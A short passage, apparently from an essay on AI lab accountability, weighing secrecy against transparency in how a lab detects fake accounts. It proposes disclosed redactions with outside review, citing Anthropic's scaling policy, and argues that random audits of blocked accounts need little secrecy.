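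Explaining exactly how the lab recognised the suspicious accounts would tell their operator what to change, but if the lab explained nothing, nobody outside could tell whether it had invented the suspicion to get rid of critics. Anthropic's scaling policy offers a partial model. The company may remove details from its risk reports for reasons such as public safety, but it must disclose that it has done so and tries to explain briefly why. In some cases outside reviewers see the fuller version and comment publicly on whether the removals were reasonable. A lab could do the same with its methods for detecting fake accounts.

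The audit needs much less secrecy, because an operator who knows that the lab will examine 2,000 random blocks can't choose which ones.
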